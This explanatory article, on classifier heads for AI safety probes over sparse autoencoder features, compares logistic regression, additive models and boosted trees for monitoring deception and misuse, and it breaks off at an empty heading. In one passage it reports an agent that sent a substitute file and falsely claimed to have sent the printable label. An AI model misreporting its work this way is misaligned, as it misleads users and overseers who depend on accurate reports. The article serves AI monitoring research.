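# Should safety probes over sparse autoencoder features use gradient boosted trees?

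## What are safety probes, sparse autoencoders and boosted trees?

A safety probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and flags signs of deception, harmful intent or hazardous knowledge. The standard probe is linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the activations and flags the text when the sum passes a threshold. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the same activations as a long list of features. Nearly all the features are zero for any given piece of text, and many correspond to something a person can name.

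A monitoring team that runs its texts through an SAE gets a table with one row per text and thousands of columns, one per feature. The team then has to choose a classifier head, the model that turns a row into a score. Logistic regression is the usual choice for probes, but many practitioners try gradient boosted trees first on tabular data. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used both to detect machine-written text. They fitted a logistic regression to SAE features, then trained XGBoost, a common implementation of boosted trees, on the same features to see whether the linear model was missing anything. A safety team would build its probe in the same way, although machine-written text is not a safety target in itself.

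### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. To make a probe, a team runs labelled texts through the model, stores the activations from one or more layers, and fits a classifier that predicts the labels from them. Training the probe does not change the language model.

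The main alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the conversation and gives a verdict. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of the service. A probe adds only the work of running a small classifier, because the watched model already computes its activations to answer. On prompts that seek help with cyberattacks, their best probes roughly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro as monitors, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put misuse probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured a 0.6% slowdown in the model's output on a working server with 64 concurrent users and one additional graphics processor for the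 probe.

Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, has two steps:

$$s = b + \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th input, $w_j$ is its weight, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the predicted probability that the text is a positive example, such as a harmful request. The sum $s$ is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, 2.2 means about 90%, and −4.6 means about 1%. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Each input adds $w_j x_j$ to the sum regardless of the other inputs, so a person can read a linear probe one weight at a time.

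### Sparse autoencoders

The weights on raw activations are hard to read all the same, because a single entry of the activation vector tends to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE tries to separate them. Its encoder turns the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer vector $\mathbf{z}$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from $\mathbf{z}$:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

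The ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one SAE feature. Training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with total feature activity, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. Minimizing the sum favors describing each token with a few active features and leaving the rest at zero. This training uses no labels for deception or harm, so the features exist before anyone decides what to detect with them.

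The penalty also shrinks the features that should be active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed it and instead kept only the $k$ largest values for each token, setting all others to zero. Both designs produce the same kind of output. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A head given only the features cannot use the remaining variance, which is up to 35% of the total.

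Templeton and colleagues use two tests of whether a feature is interpretable. When the feature is active, the concept in its description should reliably be present in the text, and when a researcher raises or lowers the feature by hand, the model's behaviour should change to match. Their best-known feature activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, though it also activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A description can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" covers all of those cases and scores highly on a common automatic test, but it wrongly predicts that the feature will activate on all other uses of the word.

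*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a feature's description as a hypothesis to test on unseen text that includes near misses. It also cautions that a feature can predict a label well even if the language model doesn't use that feature in its own computation. Such a feature can still be useful in a monitor, but it wouldn't explain why the model misbehaved.

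### Trees, forests, boosting and additive models

A decision tree is a set of nested threshold tests. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024), each internal node holds one feature and one threshold. An input goes left if its value for that feature is at or below the threshold and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a score. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues show a small tree for prompts about bioweapons in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. It uses three SAE features, which fire on dangerous pathogens, on turning something into an aerosol, and on keeping a pathogen viable. All its thresholds are close to zero, so each test in effect checks whether the feature fired at all.

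A random forest trains many trees independently, each on its own random resample of the training data, and averages their predictions so that their errors partly cancel.

Gradient boosting instead grows its trees in sequence, and each new tree reduces the errors left by those before it. As *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes it, each tree sends the input to one of its leaves, and the prediction is the sum of the scores on those leaves. For a classifier, this sum is again a log-odds. The main limit on what each tree can express is its depth, which *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?* (2026) defines as the largest number of tests on any path from the root to a leaf.

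A generalized additive model (GAM) keeps the sum of logistic regression but replaces each straight line with a curve:

$$s = b + \sum_j g_j(z_j)$$

The curve $g_j$ might rise steeply when a feature first fires and then flatten out. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

Unlike logistic regression and a GAM, trees more than one test deep can include interactions, where one feature's effect on the log-odds depends on the value of another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds of harm are −6 for a prompt that mentions neither a pathogen nor an aerosol, −4 for one that mentions only a pathogen, and −5 for one that mentions only an aerosol. The pathogen adds 2 and the aerosol adds 1, so an additive model predicts −3 for a prompt with both, a probability of about 5%. If the true log-odds for such prompts are +2, a probability of about 88%,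 the interaction is the difference of 5. Dugan and colleagues trained XGBoost to find out whether their features had large interactions.

The compute needed to run a probe does not help much with the choice of head, because the SAE uses most of it and both heads need the SAE. The boosted model of Dugan and colleagues had 150 trees with at most six tests on a path, so it made at most 900 comparisons per text. A linear probe on an activation vector of length $d$ needs $d$ multiplications per token, and an SAE encoder with 16,384 features, the size they used at each of four layers, needs 16,384 times as many. A probe on the raw activations does not need the encoder.

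### Deception, harmful intent and hazardous knowledge

The phrase "safety probe" covers three detection targets that call for different labels.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts a report as deceptive when it materially misleads the user about the task, the model's actions or the outcome, whatever the model may have "intended". In one case, a user asked an agent to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. If it had admitted the failure, its report would have counted as honest. Such a report can't be judged from its text alone, because the judgment depends on what the agent had already seen. And because deception is something the model does, a feature that fires on the topic of lying is not a deception detector. Templeton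 and colleagues, who found features for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

Harmful intent refers to what the user is trying to do. The Gemini probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, an area Kramár and colleagues chose partly because such requests are hard to tell apart from those of security professionals. The user's intent also has to be distinguished from the model's response. If a user asks for working malware and the model refuses, only the request is harmful. Alfano and colleagues therefore label each stretch of a conversation separately, so that their probe can flag a harmful request, stop flagging during a refusal, and flag again if the model later starts to help.

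Whether knowledge is hazardous depends on its content. A passage on how to keep a pathogen alive in the air is hazardous whether a vaccine researcher or an attacker asked for it. The bioweapons classifiers of Bricken and colleagues come closest to detecting hazardous knowledge, since they are meant to detect when a prompt leads the model to represent dangerous biology. But their labels, harmful and harmless, mix a prompt's content with the asker's purpose.

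What a probe is meant to detect may well affect which classifier head works best. A few topic features could be enough to recognise hazardous content. Intent seems more likely to depend on topic and purpose in combination, and deception on a mismatch between the information in the model's context and the statements in its output. This is a conjecture about where interactions between features might matter, and only direct comparisons of the heads can test it.

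### How to measure a probe

The most common measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain it as the chance that the classifier gives a positive example a higher score than a negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC is convenient for comparing heads because it needs no threshold.

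A working monitor needs a threshold, and false alarms annoy users or take up reviewers' time. Teams therefore fix the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless examples that may set off the alarm, and report the true positive rate, which is the share of true cases caught at that setting. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, fitted a logistic probe to SAE features of harmful and benign prompts and set its threshold so that at most 5% of the benign validation prompts triggered it.

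The same probe can look good on one measure and poor on the other. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on raw activations to detect false claims by agents and tested it on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs. Its AUC was 0.979, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all 37. These rates somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because the false positive rate is a share of turns while the catch rate is a share of runs, and a run with many turns has many chances to raise a false alarm.

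A probe is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the texts it gives a probability of 0.8 are positive. A probe can rank texts well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, doubling every log-odds raises a predicted 73% to 88%, but the AUC stays the same because the order of the texts doesn't change.

Each of these figures describes the data it was measured on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is used on. Kramár and colleagues encountered it when they applied probes trained on short prompts to very long ones. Kantamneni and colleagues created it deliberately by translating test sentences into another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

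### Two comparisons to keep apart

The question "Do trees on SAE features beat a linear probe?" combines two comparisons. One is between a tree-based and a linear head on the same input, and the other is between SAE features and raw activations under the same head. If XGBoost on SAE features beats logistic regression on raw activations, the gain could come from either change or from another difference, such as pooling, which reduces a feature's values over all the tokens of a text to one number. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for matched studies that fix the model, layer, data split, labels and tuning effort, and vary one part of the pipeline at a time.

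Few studies test every combination of input and head. Kantamneni and colleagues tried five heads on raw activations, including XGBoost, but only logistic regression on SAE features, so their results bear mainly on the choice of input. The experiment by Dugan and colleagues bears on the choice of head, but their neural baseline is a language model fine-tuned for the task, a much heavier method than a probe on frozen activations. Bricken and colleagues made both comparisons on the same bioweapons prompts, using logistic regression and a decision tree on each kind of input. However, they used a single tree, with no later trees to correct its errors, and a poor score for one tree is weak evidence about a boosted sum of 150.

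## What kind of table do sparse autoencoder features make?

A classifier head needs one row per text, but an SAE produces one list of features per token. A team therefore has to reduce each text's lists to one row, and it usually drops most of the columns too. Both steps affect how much a tree could find that a linear model would miss.

### From tokens to a row

A text of $T$ tokens gives $T$ activations, and the SAE encoder turns each activation into $K$ feature values. The value of feature $j$ at token $t$ is $z_{t,j}$. The table below shows four ways to pool these values for the text "The anthrax vaccine works". The numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token.

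| | Pathogens | Medicines | Aerosols |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| anthrax | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| vaccine | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| works | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pooled: last token | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pooled: mean | 2 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Pooled: sum | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Pooled: maximum | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Maximum pooling takes the largest value of each feature:

$$\bar z_j = \max_{1 \le t \le T} z_{t,j}$$

Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token in their main experiments, as most probing studies do. This makes sense for raw activations because a language model computes each token's activation from that token and the ones before it, so the last activation can summarise the whole text. It suits sparse features less well. In the example, the pathogen feature is back at zero by the last word. The mean includes every activation, but it dilutes a feature that fires once in a long text. The maximum keeps the strongest activation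 at full size, so one stray activation can change the row.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) compared last-token values with maxima over tokens in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their detector, RAGLens, flags answers that contradict or go beyond the documents given to a language model. It pools over the answer's tokens only, although each activation also reflects the question and documents that came before. On the three tasks of the RAGTruth dataset, switching from last-token values to maxima, with the same head and selection method, raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.82 for summaries, from 0.81 to 0.88 for answers to questions, and from 0.83 to 0.85 for descriptions of structured data. Kantamneni and colleagues saw a similar effect. Their SAE probes beat probes on raw activations on 2.2% of datasets with last-token features and on 19.6% with maxima,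 though the latter figure fell to 8.7% once the competing probes could also combine tokens.

With raw activations, however, maximum pooling can hurt performance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes linear probes fitted at the last token and then applied to every token, with the maximum as the score. They did worse in every case than probes applied only at the last token. A direction fitted at one position may mean little at others, whereas SAEs are normally trained on all positions. The best pooling method also depends on the task. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), last-token pooling worked best for detecting environmental content, and maximum pooling worked best for social and governance content.

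Pooling can also come before encoding. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) averages the activations over a span of text and trains the SAE on those averages, so each span gets one sparse list of features. Averaging the features after encoding would give different numbers, because the encoder sets negative values to zero. A feature that one token would have activated can disappear if the rest of the span pulls the average down.

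The last step is to label the row. In RAGLens, the label is 1 if the answer contains any unsupported content, and the row does not record where that content appears.

### Why the maximum works for rare features

Xiong and colleagues support their choice of pooling with a theorem about the mutual information between a feature and the label. Mutual information is how much knowing the feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label on average, measured in bits. For a yes/no label, it ranges from 0 (the feature is useless) to at most 1.

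The theorem considers one feature and makes three assumptions:

- The feature fires on each token with probability $p_1$ in positive texts and $p_0$ in negative ones, independently of the other tokens.
- When it fires, the size of the activation has the same distribution in positive and negative texts.
- Firing is so rare that the expected number of activations per text, $T\bar p$, is far below 1, where $\bar p$ is the average of $p_1$ and $p_0$.

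If $\pi$ is the share of positive texts and $y$ is the label, then

$$I(\bar z; y) \approx \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{2\ln 2}\cdot\frac{T\,(p_1-p_0)^2}{\bar p}$$

The first step of the proof considers only whether the feature fired anywhere in the text, which has probability $1-(1-p)^T$, or about $Tp$ when $Tp$ is small. The size of the maximum adds almost no information about the label, because a text rarely has more than one activation, and a single activation has the same distribution under both labels.

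The information therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text. Reading only the last token corresponds to $T=1$, so the maximum over 100 tokens carries about 100 times as much information. Suppose there are equal numbers of positive and negative texts, and a feature fires on 12 of every 10,000 tokens in the positive texts and 8 of every 10,000 in the negative ones. One token then gives about 0.00003 bits, and the maximum over 100 tokens gives about 0.003 bits.

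The formula also requires $p_1$ and $p_0$ to be close, because its proof uses a second-order expansion. If a feature fires only in positive texts and the labels are balanced, the formula gives about $0.36\,Tp_1$ bits, but the exact value is near $0.5\,Tp_1$. This error doesn't change the argument for pooling.

The assumptions themselves are more doubtful. A feature for a topic tends to fire repeatedly in a text about that topic, so its activations aren't independent. Firing also isn't always rare enough. In an SAE with 16,384 features and 100 active per token, the average feature fires about 1.2 times in a 200-token text.

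The assumption about activation size matters most for the choice of head, because if it held, knowing whether a feature fired would give nearly all the information in its column, and further thresholds or a curve would add almost nothing. In RAGLens itself, though, one feature fires on unsupported numbers and dates, and the predicted risk rises steadily with the strength of the activation.

### More columns than rows

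Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features, and at most 1,024 training texts per task, so their widest table had nearly a thousand columns for every row. Dugan and colleagues had more rows than columns, with about 610,000 training documents and 65,536 columns made by joining the maxima from four layers. Confirmed cases of deception are hard to collect, so a safety team is more likely to have a wide table.

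No entry is negative, and most are zero if the text is short or the SAE is large. With 100 active features per token, a 200-token text has at most 20,000 nonzero entries. That is 2% of the columns for a million-feature SAE, but a 16,384-feature SAE has fewer than 20,000 columns in total, so a pooled table from a small SAE can be fairly dense.

Most teams cut the columns before they fit a head. Kantamneni and colleagues rank features by mean difference:

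$$d_j = \left|\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\bar z_{ij} - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0}\bar z_{ij}\right|$$

Here $\bar z_{ij}$ is the pooled value of feature $j$ in text $i$, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positive and negative training texts. They kept the top 16 features when they wanted a readable probe and the top 128 when they wanted a better one. Xiong and colleagues rank by mutual information instead. They sort each feature's values into 50 bins and compute

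$$I_j = \sum_{b}\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} p(b,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(b,y)}{p(b)\,p(y)}$$

where $p(b,y)$ is the share of training texts that fall in bin $b$ and have label $y$. They keep the top 1,000 features.

Rankings by mean difference and by mutual information can disagree because the mean difference depends on a feature's scale. Suppose one feature fires with value 0.4 in half of the positive texts and none of the negative ones, while another fires with value 20 in 52% of positive texts and 50% of negative ones. Their mean differences are 0.2 and 0.4, so the second feature ranks higher by mean difference, although it is almost useless. With balanced labels, the first feature has 0.31 bits of mutual information with the label, and the second has 0.0003.

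Selecting features by mutual information seems to lose little for a linear head. With logistic regression on maxima, using only the selected features instead of all of them raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.77 on RAGTruth's summaries and from 0.83 to 0.85 on its question answering, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.80 on structured data.

Selecting features by either ranking can also remove ones that trees could use. Both rankings score each feature alone, so a feature that matters only in combination with another can score near zero. If a team selects columns this way and then finds that XGBoost adds nothing, the selection may be part of the reason.

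### False discoveries

Ranking thousands of columns also turns up features that predict the label by chance. If none of 32,768 features were related to the label, about 1,600 would pass a significance test at the 5% level. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) proposes model-X knockoffs, a statistical method, to address this.

For each real column, the method generates a fake one, the knockoff. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real columns, but the labels play no part in making them. Enkhbayar then fits one logistic regression to the real and fake columns together, with an L1 penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Each feature gets the score

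$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of the real column and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of its knockoff. If a feature is useless, its real and fake columns are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. Let $A(t)$ be the number of features that score $t$ or higher, and $B(t)$ the number that score $-t$ or lower. The method finds the smallest $t$ for which

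$$\frac{1+B(t)}{\max(1,\,A(t))} \le q$$

and keeps the $A(t)$ features at or above it.

The constant $q$ is the target false discovery rate, the expected share of false finds among the features kept.

Enkhbayar tried this on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, with sentiment as the label and a 32,768-feature SAE for the small language model Pythia-70M. With a target of at most 10% false finds, the method kept 129 of 512 candidate features, so at most about 13 of the 129 should be false. The method doesn't guarantee a limit on how many relevant features it misses, so Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other three quarters of the candidates carry no relevant signal.

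The knockoff method has two weaknesses on SAE tables. First, this version needs more rows than columns, so Enkhbayar initially cut the 32,768 features to the 512 with the highest average activation. That cut could easily remove a feature for a rare and dangerous topic. Second, the knockoffs come from a Gaussian (bell-curve) model, although real columns are never negative and often exactly zero. If the knockoffs imitate the real columns poorly, the 10% target may not hold.

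Knockoffs can't remove a pattern that is real in the dataset but irrelevant to the task. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated human from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82 and fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and human texts more often ended in a space. Any test for chance associations would keep this feature, but it would no longer separate the two kinds of text once the formatting changed.

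### Split and absorbed features

One concept can also end up in several columns. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways this happens.

In feature splitting, a concept splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE, as when "math" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had separate features for words starting with uppercase "L" and lowercase "l". A linear head can recover the broader concept by giving both columns the same weight. Split features may not fire on the same token, but a text about algebra is more likely than most to mention geometry, so their columns are often correlated after pooling. Shifting weight from one column to the other then has little effect on the head's predictions.

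Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE for the same model had a feature that fired on words starting with S, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead and also carried the information about the first letter. Chanin and colleagues checked this by setting the "short" feature to zero, which strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, setting that feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

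Training for sparsity causes absorption. The word "short" always starts with S, so the SAE can add the S direction to the "short" feature and leave the general "starts with S" feature off. The reconstruction is just as good with one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy SAE trained on four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. But when a specific feature fired only alongside a more general one, the SAE's version of the general feature stayed off whenever the specific one fired.

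In a table, that silence is a zero in the "starts with S" column. It looks like any other zero but is really a missing value, since the concept was present. Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of language-model SAEs and found absorption in all of them, with more in wider and sparser ones. They warn that this may make single features unreliable classifiers. For instance, a general deception feature might not fire on one particular kind of deception. Jin, Wang and colleagues, in *C²R*, still describe both problems as widespread in large SAEs, and reduce them with a training penalty on similar features that fire together.

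Absorption could give trees a small advantage. Suppose a concept adds 2 to the log-odds of harm whether it appears in the general column, the specific one, or both, and each column holds only 0 or 1. A linear head can give each column a weight of 2, which is right when only one is on. But after maximum pooling, a long text can have both on, and the linear head then adds 4 instead of 2. A tree can represent "either one" exactly with two splits. To learn this, it needs enough rows in which the specific feature fires, and a table of 1,000 rows may contain only a handful.

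### Does the size of an activation matter?

Some zeros replace values that were too small to keep. The encoder computes a weighted sum for each feature, and its activation function then sets most of these sums to zero. Xiong and colleagues compared the values before and after that step, using an SAE for Llama3.2-1B that keeps only the 32 largest values per token. The figures are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples, so guessing scores 0.5. AggreFact and TofuEval are collections of summaries labeled for factual errors.

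| Dataset | Before the activation function | After it |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.7810 | 0.7606 |
| AggreFact | 0.7308 | 0.6939 |
| TofuEval | 0.6865 | 0.5637 |

The earlier values did better on all three, and on TofuEval the sparse values were not far above guessing. These results come from one small model with a very sparse SAE, so the gap may be narrower elsewhere.

In a table of these earlier values, nearly every entry is nonzero, and entries can be negative. The table is also much closer to the raw activations, because each feature's value before the activation function is a weighted sum of the raw activation's entries plus a constant. For a single token, a linear head on these values is thus a linear probe on the raw activation. Only pooling over several tokens makes the two differ, so the improvement is weak evidence that the SAE itself helps.

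Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, instead discarded the sizes of the feature activations. They tested three Gemma 2 models on tasks that included detecting toxic text, harmful prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They summed each feature's activations over all tokens and fitted logistic regression either to the sums or to on/off values that were 1 when the sum exceeded 1. In some variants, they kept only the 20 or 50 strongest features at each token before summing. The on/off version of the full feature set did about as well as the best of these variants.

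Their scores fell as the SAEs got wider, and fell most without the on/off step. Kantamneni and colleagues, who selected columns first, found that width made little difference and that on/off values did not significantly help. The results may differ because a wider SAE adds many irrelevant columns, which lower scores more when they aren't removed.

If on/off values are enough, a flexible head has much less to learn. A GAM on 0/1 columns is the same model as logistic regression, because a straight line fits any two points. A tree has only one possible threshold per column, so it can do better only by using interactions between columns. For some columns, on/off values do look sufficient. In the peer reviews that Dugan and colleagues studied, a feature for double colons after bold headings fired in 11 human reviews and 54,293 GPT-4o reviews, so a review where it fired was almost certainly written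 by GPT-4o rather than a human.

However, Gallifant and colleagues fitted only linear heads. On/off values may help logistic regression because they stop a feature that fires many times in a long text from dominating the sum. A GAM or a tree could also limit the effect of large values while still using the differences among smaller ones. In RAGLens, a GAM beat logistic regression on the same features, which suggests that the sizes of the values contain information that a linear model misses, at least for detecting unsupported answers.

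## What can boosted trees and additive models learn that a linear probe cannot?

A boosted tree model can outperform a linear probe on the same features because it can learn nonlinear effects of individual features and interactions between features. A generalized additive model (GAM) can learn the nonlinear effects but not the interactions. This difference matters to a safety team because single-feature curves are easier to inspect than interactions and take less data to learn.

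### One boosting step

XGBoost starts by giving every row the same log-odds and then adds trees one at a time. Before each tree, it computes two numbers for every row $i$ from the current predicted probability $p_i$ and the label $y_i$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless):

$$g_i = p_i - y_i, \qquad h_i = p_i(1-p_i)$$

The first is the slope of the logistic loss, which is simply the error of the prediction. The second is the curvature of the loss. It peaks at 0.25 when $p_i$ is 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as the prediction becomes more confident. Chen and Guestrin use the two numbers to approximate the loss by a parabola, so that the new tree has to minimise

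$$\sum_i\left(g_i f_i + \tfrac12 h_i f_i^2\right) + \gamma T + \tfrac12\lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{T} w_\ell^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the score that the tree gives row $i$, $T$ is the number of leaves, and $w_\ell$ is the score on leaf $\ell$, also called its weight. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ penalise extra leaves and large weights. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the one in SAE training.)

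All rows on a leaf get the same score $w$. If $G$ and $H$ are the sums of $g_i$ and $h_i$ over those rows, the leaf contributes $Gw + \tfrac12(H+\lambda)w^2$, which is lowest at

$$w^* = -\frac{G}{H+\lambda}$$

At that weight the contribution is $-\tfrac12 Q$, where $Q = G^2/(H+\lambda)$. Splitting a leaf into a left and a right part therefore lowers the total by

$$\text{Gain} = \tfrac12\left(Q_{\text{left}} + Q_{\text{right}} - Q_{\text{unsplit}}\right) - \gamma$$

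XGBoost computes this gain for candidate thresholds on every feature, makes the best split, and repeats the search inside the two new leaves.

Suppose a table has 1,000 rows, half of them harmful, and one feature fires in 20 rows, of which 18 are harmful. Every prediction starts at 0.5, with $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0$. Each harmful row has $g=-0.5$, each harmless row has $g=0.5$, and every row has $h=0.25$.

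| | Rows | Harmful | $G$ | $H$ | Leaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 20 | 18 | −8 | 5 | 1.33 |
| Feature at zero | 980 | 482 | 8 | 245 | −0.03 |

The gain is $\tfrac12(64/6 + 64/246 - 0) \approx 5.46$. XGBoost multiplies each leaf weight by a learning rate, 0.3 by default, before adding it to the log-odds. This raises the log-odds of the active rows by 0.4, which moves their probability from 50% to 60%. If the next trees make the same split, the probability reaches 67% after two trees and 76% after four, and continues toward the observed 90%. Logistic regression could learn this too, because an on-or-off column needs only one weight.

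XGBoost's default settings can keep trees from isolating rare features, though. The documentation lists a default minimum child weight of 1, which rules out any split that leaves a side with $H$ below 1. With $h=0.25$ per row, the first tree can't isolate a feature that fires in fewer than four rows. The limit is stricter when harmful rows are scarce. If 1% of the rows are harmful and training starts from that rate, $h$ is about 0.01 per row, and the feature must fire in at least 102 rows, even if all of them are harmful. A team with 50 confirmed cases of deception would need to lower this setting. Logistic regression has no such cut-off, although its penalty also keeps the weights of rare features small.

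Users don't need to handle zeros specially. When a table stores only its nonzero entries, Chen and Guestrin's algorithm scans only those entries. For each threshold, it tries sending all rows without a stored value to the left branch, then to the right, and keeps the better direction. A zero caused by feature absorption goes the same way as any other zero, so a single split can't tell them apart.

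### Curves within one feature

Suppose the harm rate is 1% when a feature is at zero and 50% whenever it is active, whether its value is 2 or 10. The log-odds of harm are −4.6 when the feature is at zero and 0 when it is active. A straight line that is right at 0 and 2 has a slope of 2.3, so at 10 it gives log-odds of 18, which is near certainty. A line that is right at 0 and 10 gives a harm rate of only 2.5% at 2. A tree gets all three values right with one threshold between 0 and 2.

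On/off values would also solve this problem, without trees. A learned threshold is better when weak activations are mostly noise, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which fires weakly on other landmarks. The right cut-off is then above zero, and the model can learn it from the training data.

Trees of depth one can learn only such curves. Each tree tests one feature, so its score depends only on that feature. The trees that test feature $j$ add up to a step function $g_j(z_j)$, and the whole model is the sum of these functions, which is a GAM. XGBoost therefore fits a GAM when its maximum depth is set to 1.

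XGBoost's penalty doesn't favour gentle curves over sharp ones. *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?* shows that, for one feature, a generalised form of the penalty corresponds to total variation, the total amount by which a curve rises and falls. A sudden jump of 2 has the same total variation as a gradual rise of 2.

Ordinary boosting picks the best available split for every tree. If two columns carry nearly the same information, as split autoencoder features often do, most of the trees can end up using the slightly better one. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the explainable boosting machine as open-source software in *InterpretML*. This method instead grows a small tree on each feature in turn, then repeats the cycle. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains that the model stays additive because each tree may use only one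 feature. A very low learning rate makes the order of the features unimportant. The curve for each feature is a lookup table, so a prediction takes one lookup per feature and a sum. Xiong and colleagues fitted the curves of RAGLens with this kind of boosting.

Step functions need many small steps to approximate a steady slope, and the number of steps grows with the number of sloped features. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) count linear functions of many variables among the hardest for tree ensembles to approximate. They simulated 100 inputs, five with a strong joint nonlinear effect and 30 with linear effects. A model with both tree rules and linear terms beat models with only one of the two. If harm depends on dozens of SAE features that each add a little evidence, a linear probe may do better than trees on a small dataset.

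### When an "and" is not an interaction

A linear probe can represent some combinations of features well, although many people expect trees to do better because harm often depends on a combination of things. Suppose one feature fires on malware and another on evading antivirus software, and the harm rate is 1% with neither and 10% with either one alone.

In log-odds, these rates are −4.60 and −2.20, so each feature adds 2.40. A model that is additive in log-odds therefore predicts −4.60 + 2.40 + 2.40 = 0.20 when both features fire, which is a probability of 55%. Equivalently, each feature multiplies the odds by 11, from 1:99 with neither feature to 1:9 with one and 11:9 with both. If the true rate with both features is 55%, the features do not interact in log-odds, even though harm is likely only when both fire.

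If the true rate is 95%, the log-odds are 2.94, and the interaction is 2.94 − 0.20, or about 2.7. A linear probe trained on such data would not stay at 55%, because the fit adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Take 10,000 rows in which each feature fires in a tenth of the rows, independently of the other. The best-fitting logistic regression then predicts the following:

| Features active | Rows | True harm rate | Logistic regression |
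|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8,100 | 1% | 0.7% |
| Malware only | 900 | 10% | 12% |
| Evasion only | 900 | 10% | 12% |
| Both | 100 | 95% | 73% |

The linear probe underestimates the risk when both features fire, but it ranks the four groups correctly, so its AUC is as high as these two features allow. At a threshold of 50%, it flags the same rows as a tree would. Modeling the interaction improves only the probabilities here, but it can also change the ranking when other features contribute to the sum.

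### Sign reversals

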